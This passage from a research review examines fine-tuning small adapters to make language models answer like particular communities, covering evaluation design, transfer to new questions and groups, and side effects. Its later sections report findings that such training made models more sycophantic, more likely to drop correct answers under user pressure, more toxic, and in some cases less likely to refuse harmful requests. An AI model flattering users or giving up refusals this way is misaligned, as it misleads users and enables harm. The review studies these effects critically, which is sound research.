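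Confidence intervals often leave out the variation between training runs. Zhao and colleagues resampled their test questions 1,000 times to check whether the gaps between groups were real. This shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions, but not how much it depends on the training seed, because every resample uses the same trained adapters. Their results for four base models partly substitute for several seeds, and the order of the political groups and of the two genders was the same in all four. But even with no real difference, two groups would come out in the same order in all four models one time in eight. Training several seeds per group would settle whether the differences are real, and a short LoRA run costs only a few dollars.

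### What a credible evaluation reports

- The definition of the community, the source of the human answers and the number of respondents behind each figure.
- Mode match and a distributional distance together, with scores for random answers, for the base model with a good persona prompt, and for a fresh sample of real respondents.
- How the researcher obtained the model's answers, including the temperature, the number of samples and the share of refusals.
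- Results with shuffled options and several wordings, at least one of them in a format the adapter did not see in training.
- What the researcher kept out of training, and how they removed paraphrases and near-duplicates.
- The adapter's score on other groups as well as its own.
- At least three seeds per group, with the spread between them.
- For written replies, blind judgements by members of the community, or a model judge whose agreement with members of that same community the researcher has measured.

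## Whether adapters carry over to new questions, new groups and free conversation

A community that trains an adapter on survey answers will usually want it to handle questions that no survey has asked, and to reply in ordinary prose. Its ability to do so depends on how much the new use differs from the training data. SubPOP had the most encouraging result. Its adapters came 34% to 42% closer to the answers in a survey they had never seen than the same models with the best prompt. Most other tests on new questions found less improvement.

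### New groups, familiar questions

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tested whether an adapter can answer for combinations of attributes missing from its training data. They took the answers of 2,012 people in Singapore to 214 World Values Survey questions and defined 98 subgroups of at least 30 respondents each, by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, alone or in pairs. The 50 training subgroups included Buddhists, Malays and women aged 25 to 34. The 48 test subgroups paired age with ethnicity, age with religion, or ethnicity with religion. Each of the 20,877 examples matched one question with one subgroup's most common answer.

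Training LoRA adapters raised the average accuracy of seven small open-weight models on the unseen subgroups from 45.0% to 62.4%, a gain of 17.4 percentage points. The gain was 36.4 points for Sailor2-8B, a Southeast Asian model, but only 2.9 for Phi-4-mini. Every prompt, before and after training, told the model to answer as a typical Singaporean from the subgroup, so these gains are in addition to any effect of the persona prompt. GPT-4.1 scored 57.4% with the same prompts and no training. The learning rate of 0.000001 is far below the usual range for LoRA, so some of the models may have been undertrained.

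Some of the unseen subgroups contain nearly the same people as subgroups used in training. The survey includes 525 Buddhists in Singapore, and 517 of them are Chinese, so the test subgroup "Chinese Buddhists" is almost identical to the training subgroup "Buddhists". The same is true of Malay Muslims and Malays, and of Indian Hindus and Hindus. Six of the eight subgroups that combine ethnicity and religion make up at least 94% of a training subgroup. Subgroups that combine age and religion overlap much less with the training subgroups. For example, Buddhists aged 45 to 54 are 22% of all Buddhists and 30% of their age group.

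| Unseen subgroups | Persona prompt (%) | Persona prompt and adapter (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity and religion | 45.8 | 64.7 | 18.9 |
| Age and ethnicity | 43.4 | 61.9 | 18.5 |
| Age and religion | 45.6 | 61.9 | 16.4 |

The gain is smallest where the overlap is smallest, but it is still large there, so shared members explain only a little of it. The repeated questions are a bigger concern, because all 214 appear in both training and testing. On 49 of them, every subgroup has the same most common answer. An adapter that learned one answer per question for the whole of Singapore would get those 49 right for every subgroup, and many of the others right for most subgroups. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models learned to build a persona out of its parts. To support that, they would need to show that the adapters do better than one national answer per question, especially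 on questions that divide Singaporeans. For example, when asked how essential it is to democracy that governments tax the rich to support the poor, people aged 25 to 34 most often chose 5 out of 10, while people over 65 most often chose 10.

CuMA's test on unseen profiles has the same weakness.

Whether training widened the disparity between subgroups, as Tan and colleagues also report, depends on the measure. In accuracy, the gap between the best and worst subgroups narrowed from 24% to 18% of the best score. They also measured the distance between a model's answer and the subgroup's, as a share of the scale. This error fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on average, while the gap between subgroups grew from 28% to 34% of the largest error. The gap grew only in relative terms. For the pairs of age and ethnicity, averaged over the models, the errors ranged from 0.232 to 0.313 before training and from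 0.145 to 0.215 after it, so the absolute gap shrank from 0.081 to 0.070. All the subgroups improved, but the errors of those that started furthest off fell by a smaller proportion. Among these pairs, Malays aged 55 to 64 had the second-lowest accuracy before training and gained the least.

### New years and new questions

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, removed answers, years and whole questions from the same dataset, which shows how much each removal hurts prediction. They used the General Social Survey, which has polled Americans since 1972, with 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions. They reduced every question to two options, such as agree and disagree. Their system closely resembles an adapter. A frozen language model, Alpaca-7B, turns the text of each question into a vector. A small trained network combines this vector with trained vectors for the respondent and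 the year, and predicts how likely that person is to agree.

The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen "agree" answer above a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column shows how often the predicted share of people agreeing was within five percentage points of the real share.

| Kept out of training | AUC | Within five points (%) |
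|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers to a question | 0.868 | 91.9 |
| All answers to a question in one year | 0.862 | 73.6 |
| The question itself | 0.701 | 17.5 |

The system predicted answers for missing years well. The survey began asking regularly about same-sex marriage only in the 2000s, and the system's predictions for the 1990s closely followed polls by other organisations. It did much worse on new questions. When Kim and Lee shuffled the question vectors, the AUC for missing years fell from 0.857 to 0.509, nearly chance, while shuffling the respondents' vectors lowered it only to 0.720. Much of the system's accuracy therefore depends on having learned how people usually answer each question, and for a new question it must infer this from the wording.

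With a good prompt, GPT-4o did about as well as the trained system on new questions. Kim and Lee gave it a person's demographic details and their answers to the ten most closely related questions, and it predicted 70.3% of the 2018 answers correctly. The trained system got 67.2% right when the question was new and 78.7% when it had seen other people's answers to the question. GPT-4o is far larger than Alpaca-7B, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

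Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, kept out a whole survey year and asked how many extra interviews a set of predictions is worth. They combined a survey of n people with a much larger census file of people who had never answered the questions:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{f}_{\text{census}} + \left(\bar{Y}_{\text{survey}} - \bar{f}_{\text{survey}}\right)$$

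Here $\bar{f}$ is the average predicted answer in each file, and $\bar{Y}$ is the average real answer. The term in brackets corrects the census prediction by the average error among the people interviewed. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for everybody and the survey average is 0.6. The correction subtracts 0.1, which returns the survey average of 0.6, so the predictions add nothing. Predictions help only if they are higher for people who give higher answers. If they explain a share R² of the variation between people, the survey becomes about as precise as one with n/(1 − R²) interviews.

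Wei and Zhu tested several prompted models and a Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned on earlier respondents' answers. Prompted versions of GPT-5 did best among the language models. They were as useful as 2.8% more interviews on 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, and 2.6% more on 46 health questions from another survey. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier years were as useful as 7.5% and 12.2% more interviews. The fine-tuned Qwen3 did worse than the best GPT-5 version on both surveys, but this doesn't show how much fine-tuning improved it.

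Language models may be more useful when a question is new and there is little to train on. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.44. A statistical model needed answers from around a thousand respondents to match that.

### Why these gains are smaller than SubPOP's

The two survey studies score predictions about individuals, while SubPOP scores the distribution of answers in a group. A 2.8% gain in interviews means that the predictions explained less than 3% of the variation between people. An adapter could predict individuals this poorly and still get every group's average exactly right, because people with the same age, sex and education disagree about most things.

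The measures also do not capture some of what adapters do best. Jo's temperature comparison suggests that part of SubPOP's gain may come from lower confidence. Lowering confidence evenly improves a distributional distance but does not change the AUC. Wei and Zhu's method also does not measure improvement in the overall level, since the interviews correct the level anyway.

The amount of training data does not explain the difference, as Kim and Lee had slightly more questions than SubPOP. How their system processes a question may matter more. Alpaca-7B compresses the question into a vector without any information about who will answer, whereas SubPOP's adapter changes how the model processes the group and the question together. This is a guess, because no study has tested both designs on the same split of the data.

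For a community that wants to forecast how a group will split on a new question, SubPOP's result is the relevant one. If the community wants the adapter to guess what a particular user thinks, the low figures from Wei and Zhu are closer to what that user will experience.

### Local knowledge and local values

Questions about everyday life have right answers, so they offer a clearer test of transfer than opinions do. Le Bellier kept whole question templates out of training and tested each country's soft prompt or prefix on the other five countries. Averaging the published scores gives the following gains over the untrained model, in percentage points.

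| Method | Gain on the training country | Average gain on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 11.3 | 0.7 |
| Prefix tuning | 12.3 | 5 |

Every question names its country, so the model's scores before fine-tuning already reflect what it can recall when a prompt mentions Iran or Spain. A separate persona prompt would probably add little.

With prefix tuning, every country's module improved the results for every other country. Training on Iran raised accuracy on Algeria from 55.1% to 65.7%, and training on South Korea raised it to 64.5%. Questions about South Korean snacks and school holidays probably teach a model little about Algeria. The gain more likely comes from practice with the test, because the training teaches the model to choose between four short options and reply with one letter. Le Bellier suggests that the model learns the format and also becomes more sensitive to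 cultural material in general.

The control experiment with the country names removed doesn't show where the shared gain comes from, because its questions had no right answers. Multiple-choice questions on school science would be a better control, since they have right answers and no connection with any of the six countries. If training on them also raised the Algerian score by several points, the shared gain would come from practice with the format.

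The rest of the gain on the training country, 7 points for prefix tuning and 11 for prompt tuning, must come from something specific to that country, because all six modules practised the same format. But the three wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave, so a module trained on Spain might learn only to pick whichever option looks most Spanish. That would also explain why training a soft prompt on Spain lowered accuracy on Iran from 62.0% to 58.2%, though repeated runs typically differ by several points, so the drop could be chance. A test in which all four options are common in Spain would show how much the module has learned beyond this.

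Modules seem to transfer better between some pairs of countries than others, but the evidence that this depends on cultural similarity is weak. With prompt tuning, the modules trained on Spain and Mexico were each other's best substitutes, but with prefix tuning, the module trained on China did better on Mexico than the one trained on Spain.

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of transfer, from explaining a country's values to judging by them. They surveyed 205 Sri Lankans in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 candidate values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. They then used GPT-5-Mini to turn 46,717 Sri Lankan news reports into about 150,000 short situations, each with a value and an explanation of how the situation supports it. They used Google Translate for the Sinhala versions. In the test, the model reads a question and two statements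 and decides whether one, both or neither is justifiable. The thousand test items cover the same 40 values, but the task is new to the model.

One-pass LoRA training improved two Qwen3.5 models in both English and Sinhala, reduced their invalid answers and narrowed the gap between the two languages. It did not consistently help Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual Cohere model that isn't officially optimised for Sinhala. Muthugala and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They conclude that the method, learning rate and length of training have to be chosen separately for each model.

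The improvement may not come from Sri Lankan values. All three models had only been pretrained, so almost any instruction training should reduce their invalid answers. The team also mixed in 50,000 general Sinhala instructions, which teach a model to follow requests in Sinhala on any subject. Training one model on those 50,000 alone would show how much the values data added. The values are also somewhat uncertain, because a value endorsed by 53% of 205 respondents could easily lack a majority in the country.

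### From ratings to moral judgements and games

Nie and colleagues tested whether training on ratings changes a model's judgements in situations that do not look like a survey. They trained each adapter to rate statements about one value, such as security, at 1 out of 6 and to keep the original ratings for the other nine values. As a control, they trained another adapter on the same statements with all the original ratings, so that practice with the format could not explain any difference in judgements.

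On new statements about the target value, the three models' ratings fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while their ratings of other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The harder test used posts from AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a writer who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to judge that the writer was in the wrong.

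The study's score adds the probability gained by the expected verdict to the probability lost by the opposite one, with half credit for the third verdict. Moving ten percentage points from the opposite verdict to the expected one therefore scores 20%. Averaged over the values with enough posts, Falcon3-7B scored 5.1%, Llama-3.1-8B 10.6% and Qwen3-8B 18.5%. Even Qwen3-8B's score is equivalent to a shift of only about nine percentage points.

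The results depended heavily on the value. Self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence and universalism shifted in the expected direction in all three models, but conformity did not shift in any, although its survey ratings had fallen. Nie and colleagues traced this to the wording of the conformity statements. Three quarters of them contained words about following, obeying or respecting, while statements for other values more often described something a person actively does. When GPT-4o rewrote the conformity statements as active goals, the scores rose from about −3% to between 2% and 3.6%. Rewriting the statements for three other values in terms of restraint lowered their scores in every model.

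This could be a problem for cultural adapters. Many of the questions that best separate countries are about obedience, tradition and respect for authority, which people naturally phrase as restraint. An adapter for a traditional community might answer them correctly but still give the same advice as the unadapted model when a user describes a family quarrel. The study measured three fixed verdicts, not written advice, so nobody has tested this directly.

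The models with adapters also played text-based adventure games that award points for reaching goals. Lowering the value placed on achievement reduced all three models' scores. Lowering the value placed on power raised Qwen3's score and reduced the other two models' scores. This mixed result is not surprising, because the training statements present power as wealth, status and legitimate authority, while the games measure a more ruthless kind of power.

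Training on ratings moved the AITA verdicts more than the study's two alternatives did. DPO scored between −3.6% and 1.1%. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, stayed within about one point of zero. Nie and colleagues did not try a persona prompt. A line saying that the model cares little about security would have needed no training and might have done as well as training on ratings.

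### Reacting to events without the facts

A model trained on a community's posts may have learned how its members react to news, or it may only repeat what they said about events in its training data. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) tried to distinguish between these possibilities in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*. They studied Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram, and conservative and liberal Twitter users during the 2024 American election.

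One of the events was the killing of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. Experts first labelled how each community had responded. The Russian bloggers mostly showed conspiratorial scepticism, and the Ukrainians mostly appealed to evidence and to absolute moral standards. The team then aligned a model with one side, either by fine-tuning it on posts from before the event or by telling it in the prompt that it was, for example, a pro-Russian war blogger. Next they weakened the attention components most closely associated with the event until the model failed several tests of recall. Finally, they gave the model a vague report of alleged crimes by Russian troops in an unnamed town, and a trained classifier labelled its replies.

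The aligned models' mix of responses stayed close to the real community's even without the facts. Models that were unaligned, or aligned with the opposing side, were much further away, at 0.30 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible difference. The aligned models' stances were also more consistent. Across five replies to the same prompt, their stance entropy was below 0.7 bits, while the other models' exceeded 1.2 bits. If four replies agreed and one differed, the entropy would be about 0.72 bits.

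Fine-tuning had no clear advantage over the one-sentence prompt. The base model must therefore have learned during pretraining how Russian and Ukrainian bloggers argue, and the prompt was enough to elicit it. This fits the idea that small modules mostly amplify what a model has already learned. It also suggests that communities with a large web presence need an adapter least. A village association or a small diaspora would be a more informative test, because a prompt cannot elicit what was not in the pretraining data.

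Gerard and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they removed all the facts. Even if they did, the report still mentions Russian troops, alleged crimes and the Western media, and a model that has learned how pro-Russian bloggers treated earlier accusations can easily infer how they would treat this one. The experiment shows that the stance does not depend on remembering this one event, but it can't show that the model would react as the community does to something without precedent, such as a split within the community.

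### Free conversation

Tan and colleagues also asked their Singapore models to explain their views in conversational language, although the adapters had been trained only on numbers. A Mistral model judged whether each reply or GPT-4.1's better fitted the subgroup's actual view. It judged each pair in both orders, and a tie counted as half a win.

| Change after training (percentage points) | All seven models | Sailor2-8B |
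|---|---|---|
| Correct numerical answers | +17.4 | +36.4 |
| Wins on matching the subgroup's view | +2.2 | +8.2 |
| Wins on sounding like the persona | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| Wins overall | +1.1 | +3.8 |

Very little of the gain in accuracy carried over to the models' written answers. Comparing the columns overstates the loss somewhat, because accuracy and win rate are different scales and beating GPT-4.1 is hard for a small model. But the test was also easier than a real conversation. The prompt listed the survey's answer options and asked the model which it would lean towards, so the model only had to name the option it had learned and defend it. A real user would mention the subject in passing and offer no options.

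The judge's verdicts on values are reasonably reliable. Three annotators, who were Singaporean or had lived in Singapore for years, agreed with the judge at 0.63, where 1 is perfect, and with one another at 0.61. On whether a reply sounded like the persona, their agreement with the judge was only 0.32, so the small average fall on that measure is weak evidence of a real decline.

This agrees with CultureRL's Iraqi example, in which the model rewarded for its written replies gave the national position in free text, while the model trained on survey options did not. A community that wants a chatbot should therefore include written replies in the training data and test the model on requests that don't mention a survey or its options.

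## Effects on other groups and on unrelated behaviour

Training an adapter on one group's answers can change how the model answers for other groups, how easily it gives in to a user, and whether it refuses harmful requests. The effects on other groups matter when an operator merges the adapter into the model or uses one adapter for everyone, while the effects on honesty and safety matter even if only the intended community uses the adapter.

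### Improving answers for Americans at the expense of Chinese people

Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to correct two models for the groups each model represented worst. They used a single World Values Survey question, in which respondents rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. The average answer is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. They asked each model the question 100 times for each of 63 demographic groups and measured the distance between the model's answers and the real ones. For each model, they then picked the five groups with the largest distance, allowing for small samples. All five were American for Bielik-11B and Chinese for Qwen3-4B.

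The training data were these groups' most common answers to survey questions on subjects other than religion, such as politics and family, so any improvement on the test question had to carry over from other topics. Bielik trained on 1,180 examples in 13.6 minutes and Qwen on 1,003 in 4.9 minutes, both with rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices.

| Groups tested | Bielik, trained on Americans: change in distance | Qwen, trained on Chinese people: change in distance |
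|---|---|---|
| The five training groups | −16.8% (all 5 improved) | +13.9% (4 of 5 got worse) |
| Other American groups | +6.3% (6 of 12 got worse) | −13.5% (1 of 17 got worse) |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% (3 of 23 got worse) | +1.6% (10 of 23 got worse) |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% (20 of 23 got worse) | +27.6% (16 of 18 got worse) |

Bielik improved on all its training groups but got much worse on Chinese ones. The average distance over the 58 groups outside training rose by only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not statistically significant, because Slovak gains offset part of the Chinese losses. After training, the five worst-served groups were all Chinese and aged 50 or over. The worst of them, men over 65 with little education, had a distance of 0.439, while the worst of the original five American groups had started at 0.365.

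The percentages exaggerate how uneven the trade was. Chinese groups had started closest to Bielik, at an average distance of 0.173, and ended at about 0.250. The five American training groups went from 0.342 to 0.284, so they were still slightly farther from the model than the average Chinese group. The benefit to Americans was also narrow, since the average distance over all 17 American groups fell only from 0.288 to about 0.277.

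### Did the adapter learn a culture or a number?

Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the pattern to a global shift in which Bielik's adapter learned to give higher answers for every group, bringing the model closer to Americans and Slovaks but further from the Chinese.

A global upward shift also explains the Qwen results, and better than the paper's own account does. The paper suggests that training on Chinese answers pushed Qwen towards lower, more secular answers, and that its earlier training on human feedback resisted the push. But Qwen's answers for the worst-served Chinese group moved up. Higher answers would also explain why Qwen improved for Americans.

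Both adapters therefore seem to have raised the answers, although one was trained on data from Americans and the other on data from Chinese people. This weakens the study's claim that Bielik learned something about American culture that carried over to religion. Both adapters may have learned only to pick higher numbers, as the adapters in an earlier experiment learned the position of an answer instead of its content. Repeating the question with the scale reversed would show which explanation is correct.

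Training on the most common answer makes this harder to tell. Before training, Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time for its worst-served group, American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, but 37% of the actual group chose 10 and the rest gave answers spread over the scale. When a model nearly always gives one number, the distance between its answers and the group's is smallest if that number is the group's median. Moving from 5 towards the American median therefore improves the score, even if the model has learned nothing about how Americans disagree.

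The global shift probably came from the training data. The study instead attributes it to the low-rank update itself, which it describes as changing the attention layers indiscriminately, but SubPOP's adapter had a lower rank, changed the same two matrices, and still learned different answers for 22 groups. Its training data included all 22, so it had to use the group named in the prompt to keep the loss low. Every training example for Bielik described an American. "Answer like this for Americans" fits those examples no better than "answer like this for everyone", so nothing in training favoured the narrower rule.

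The study used only one test question, so it is unclear whether the same groups would do worse on subjects such as gender roles or trust. The study also reports that the harm from Bielik's adapter grew with a group's cultural distance from the United States (correlation 0.57). It measured that distance by each country's average answer, which gave only three different distances, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between China and the other two countries.

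Any further training is likely to change some of a model's answers for other groups. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, fine-tuned the small multilingual model mT5 on text in one language and tested it on survey questions in 13 languages. Training on 2,000 sentences of news or Wikipedia text changed between 7% and 35% of the answers, depending on the languages involved. Training on passages from the Bible or the Quran changed between 9% and 43%. On average, only 14% of the changes occurred with just one training language, so most were not specific to the language of the text.

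The model in that study had to choose between two words, and a small change in probability can reverse such a choice, so chat models may be more stable. But the result shows why a study of harm to other groups needs a control adapter trained on unrelated text. Without one, Czolgowski and Iyasele cannot separate the effect of training on American opinions from the effect of training on numbered answers.

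### Does speaking for a group make a model more sycophantic?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether adapting a model to a group's opinions also makes it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. They used four chat models (OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and 13 American groups defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They adapted every model to every group with each of three methods (a persona prompt, SFT and DPO), which gave 156 versions.

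A larger model rewrote Pew poll questions as chat messages and wrote short replies supporting each answer. SFT used the replies supporting a group's most common answer. DPO paired each of these with a reply supporting a different answer. Groups in the same category had equal amounts of data, such as 28,170 pairs for each party.

The next table covers questions on which the groups' most common answers differ.

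| Method | Chose its own group's answer (%) | Chose another group's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Persona prompt | 30.2 | 28.2 |
| SFT | 37.7 | 30.3 |
| DPO | 40.6 | 28.0 |

DPO improved the match with the target group more than SFT did in 83% of the 52 model-group pairs. SFT also raised the share of answers that matched other groups, so a small part of its gain was not specific to the target. SFT may have been undertrained, because its learning rate of 0.00001 was a twentieth of SubPOP's.

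The same amount of training produced larger gains for some groups than for others. Averaged over the four models, DPO raised the match with Democrats from 40.5% to 53.4%, but the match with Republicans only from 34.9% to 41.7%. The match with women rose from 39.0% to 48.2%, and the match with men from 40.8% to 43.6%. When the team resampled the test questions, the differences by party and gender persisted, as did the difference between people who had never married and those who were married or living with a partner. The differences by education and income did not persist.

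The party gap may exist because instruction-tuned models already lean towards liberal opinions, which would make Republican views harder to train, but the study did not test this. It also cautions that unequal gains are not necessarily unfair, since groups differ in how far their opinions are from the base model's and in how much their members agree.

### Side effects that cancel in an average

To measure sycophancy, the team ran the trained adapters without a persona prompt on prompts that did not name any group. One set of prompts was 200 posts from AITA, the Reddit forum about personal conflicts that Nie and colleagues also used. Forum users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. A model judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how warmly it affirmed the poster, how far it accepted the poster's account, and how much it hedged.

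The other tests used factual questions. In some, the user doubted the right answer or suggested a wrong one. In others, after the model answered, the user asked whether it was sure. These tests produced four of the seven measures.

SFT changed the style of the replies most. Hedging fell in all 52 SFT models, typically by more than a full point, while DPO models stayed close to the originals. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPO's frozen reference model limited the change. Another possible explanation is that the larger model that wrote the training replies had instructions not to hedge, and SFT copies the style of its targets. DPO compares preferred and rejected replies that share this style, so its effect largely cancels out.

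SFT models also lost more accuracy on factual questions when the user pointed them away from the right answer. Their accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for DPO and 4.1 for persona prompts. The difference between SFT and DPO depended on the base model. With OLMo-3-7B, the loss was 11.9 points after SFT and 4.2 after DPO, but with Llama-3.1-8B, SFT did slightly better than DPO.

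The changes often went in opposite directions within one model. For example, DPO adapters for Democrats affirmed authors more warmly but accepted their accounts less. Such changes can cancel out when the measures are averaged. Across all 156 versions, the average size of the changes was twice the figure left after increases and decreases cancelled. Nine of the 52 DPO models looked almost unchanged on the combined score, although at least one of each model's seven measures had moved by more than a standard deviation.

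Only some of these changes depended on which group the model was trained on. For DPO, the target group mattered more than chance would predict for three measures: warmth towards the author, the drop in accuracy after the model was asked "are you sure?", and how often it then changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. Adapters for Republicans made all four base models less warm, and those for Democrats made three of them warmer.

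One published example gives reason to doubt that all of this is sycophancy. A father refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. The Llama adapter for Republicans told him he was in the right, but the judge gave its reply only 1 out of 5 for warmth. The adapter for Democrats questioned his decision while praising him as a concerned parent, and scored 3. The closest item in both training sets was a question about encouraging girls, on which the two parties' most common answers differed. The adapters seem to have applied a political opinion to a family dispute rather than agreed with whoever was asking. The team chose this post from those with the largest gaps between the parties, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

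Zhao and colleagues trained each adapter with only one random seed, and they used American data and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They suggest training adapters on random subsets of respondents as a control, but did not do this. If these adapters changed sycophancy as much as the adapters for real groups did, the group's identity would not be the cause.

### Toxic text after training on values

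Safety can decline after training on harmless material. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral on school maths, sentiment classification and programming, and afterwards attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded more often. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes one explanation from earlier research, that a safety-trained model's weights lie in a "safe basin" and that training for another purpose can move them out. A cultural adapter therefore needs to be compared with adapters trained on other material as well as with the base model.

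Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, made both comparisons. They trained 154 LoRA versions of Llama-2-7B, each with a different set of priorities among the ten basic human values that Nie and colleagues also used. They took 140 sets from respondents to the European Social Survey. The other 14 were extreme cases in which only one value, or one family of related values, mattered. They trained each model to write arguments that fitted its assigned values and to rate statements about those values.

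In the first test, each model continued 3,000 openings known to provoke toxic text. The second test used openings that mention a social group, such as grandfathers, and measured how often the continuation was negative about that group.

| Training data | Toxic continuations (%) | Negative about the group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 7.6 |
| Values, average of 154 models | 30.9 | 18.5 |
| None, with values described in the prompt | 17.7 | 16.3 |
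| Dialogue summaries | 17.6 | 22.4 |
| Grammar correction | 5.2 | 11.7 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9 | 15.9 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 5.9 | 15.5 |

Training on values was the only kind of training that clearly raised toxicity. Every kind of training increased negative text about groups, so that effect is not specific to values. Toxic language in the training data cannot explain the rise in toxicity, because an automatic classifier gave only five of more than 8,000 arguments a toxicity score above 50%. The cause could still be practice in arguing about social controversies rather than the values themselves. Training on the same arguments with the values assigned at random would separate these two possible causes.

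For direct harmful requests, however, models trained on particular values were rated slightly less harmful than the original model. Choi and colleagues selected the three kinds of request most strongly linked with particular values, tested models trained on those values, and had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of the responses, with 5 as the worst score. The trained models averaged 4.10 against the original's 4.31 for adult content, 3.43 against 3.51 for deception, and 3.50 against 3.94 for political campaigning. The original's high scores show that it often complied, so it had few refusals for training to remove. The study is good evidence of more toxic continuations after training, but not of lost refusals.

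The study also links particular values to particular risks. Models that prioritised hedonism were more willing to produce sexual content, which makes sense. But models that prioritised universalism (tolerance and the protection of all people) were more willing to help with deception. The study examined ten values and 25 risk categories, and about a dozen of the 250 relationships would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none were real. The surprising link between universalism and deception therefore needs a second test before anyone relies on it.

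### Refusals and truthfulness

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tested models that already refused some requests, so training could reduce their refusals. They used DPO and rank-4 LoRA adapters on eight versions of OLMo-2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, some only pretrained and others already tuned to follow instructions. Their 15 "values" were traits of a reply, such as honesty, empathy, creativity and deception, so the study is more about a model's manner than a community's opinions. For each trait, they searched existing preference datasets for pairs of answers in which only one answer showed the trait, and trained the model to prefer that answer.

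They then gave the models 500 harmful instructions. Refusals became more common after training on empathy, honesty or respect for the law, and less common after training on deception or violence. Training on creativity reduced refusals even more.

This may be because some of the pairs came from safety datasets, where one answer often refuses and the other complies. The refusal is more likely to mention the law, and the answer that complies is more likely to be creative. Training the model to prefer creative answers would then also teach it to comply, although creativity is harmless in itself.

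These refusal results come from models given both the adapter and a system prompt instructing them to express the trait. For instruction-tuned models, the prompt accounted for most of the increase in the trait. The target trait appeared in 2.8% of Mistral's replies with neither, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. Some or most of the change in refusals may therefore come from the prompt.

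The same combination made models more empathetic and validating towards users, whichever trait they had trained on. Scores on the MMLU exam and on school maths hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the average score fell by 5.6 for the pretrained Llama and rose by 4.2 for the instruction-tuned one.

### Contrast examples and general data

The most direct remedy for a global shift is to include other groups in training, so that the adapter has to use the description in the prompt. SubPOP did this with 22 groups and also matched groups outside its training data more closely. Nie and colleagues similarly included the original ratings of the nine other values in training, and those ratings changed little. They did not train a version without those ratings, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

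Czolgowski and Iyasele propose a penalty for harming other groups but have not tested it. For a set N of groups outside the target, the loss would be

$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \frac{\lambda}{|N|}\sum_{g \in N}\hat{W}_g$$

where $\hat{W}_g$ is the model's distance from group g and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Computing this requires the real answers of the other groups. A project that has those answers could also train on them directly, which is simpler. Groups left out of both the training data and the penalty would still need testing.

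Mixing in general data may protect behaviour unrelated to culture. Training on the general datasets Alpaca and Dolly reduced toxicity in Choi and colleagues' tests, but the team did not mix them with the values data. *Unforgotten Safety* treats lost refusals as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods from continual learning, which studies how models can learn new tasks without losing old ones. These methods often repeat earlier examples or penalise changes to weights that earlier abilities depend on. For a cultural adapter, the repeated examples should include harmful requests with refusals in the community's language, because English examples may not protect refusals in that language.

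Another approach is to make the target answers safer. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) fine-tuned models on replies that stay in character but respect "global citizenship" values. Compared with replies from a harmful persona, the harmfulness score fell by 0.152 for Qwen3-8B and by 0.371 for Qwen3-14B, while the persona-faithfulness score stayed above 0.63. The models' default replies were safer still, but only because they ignored the persona. DPO made Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 less harmful but also less faithful to the persona.

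A community might object that global citizenship values are the kind of outside standard its adapter was meant to replace. The objection is weak for requests to help with violence or fraud, which most communities would also refuse, but much stronger for family duties or religious rules. A project should therefore limit this kind of training to clear harms and let community members review the examples.

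### Staying close to the base model

DPO's β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its reference model. Arora and colleagues trained each trait at several values of β and measured how often the trait appeared in replies on political topics. These figures are averages over all eight models, with the system prompt.

| Trait | β = 0.01 (%) | β = 0.1 (%) | β = 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
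| Fairness | 82.4 | 46.9 | 39.4 |
| Honesty | 59.0 | 24.6 | 16.0 |
| Open-mindedness | 55.2 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Empathy | 68.6 | 70.6 | 57.0 |

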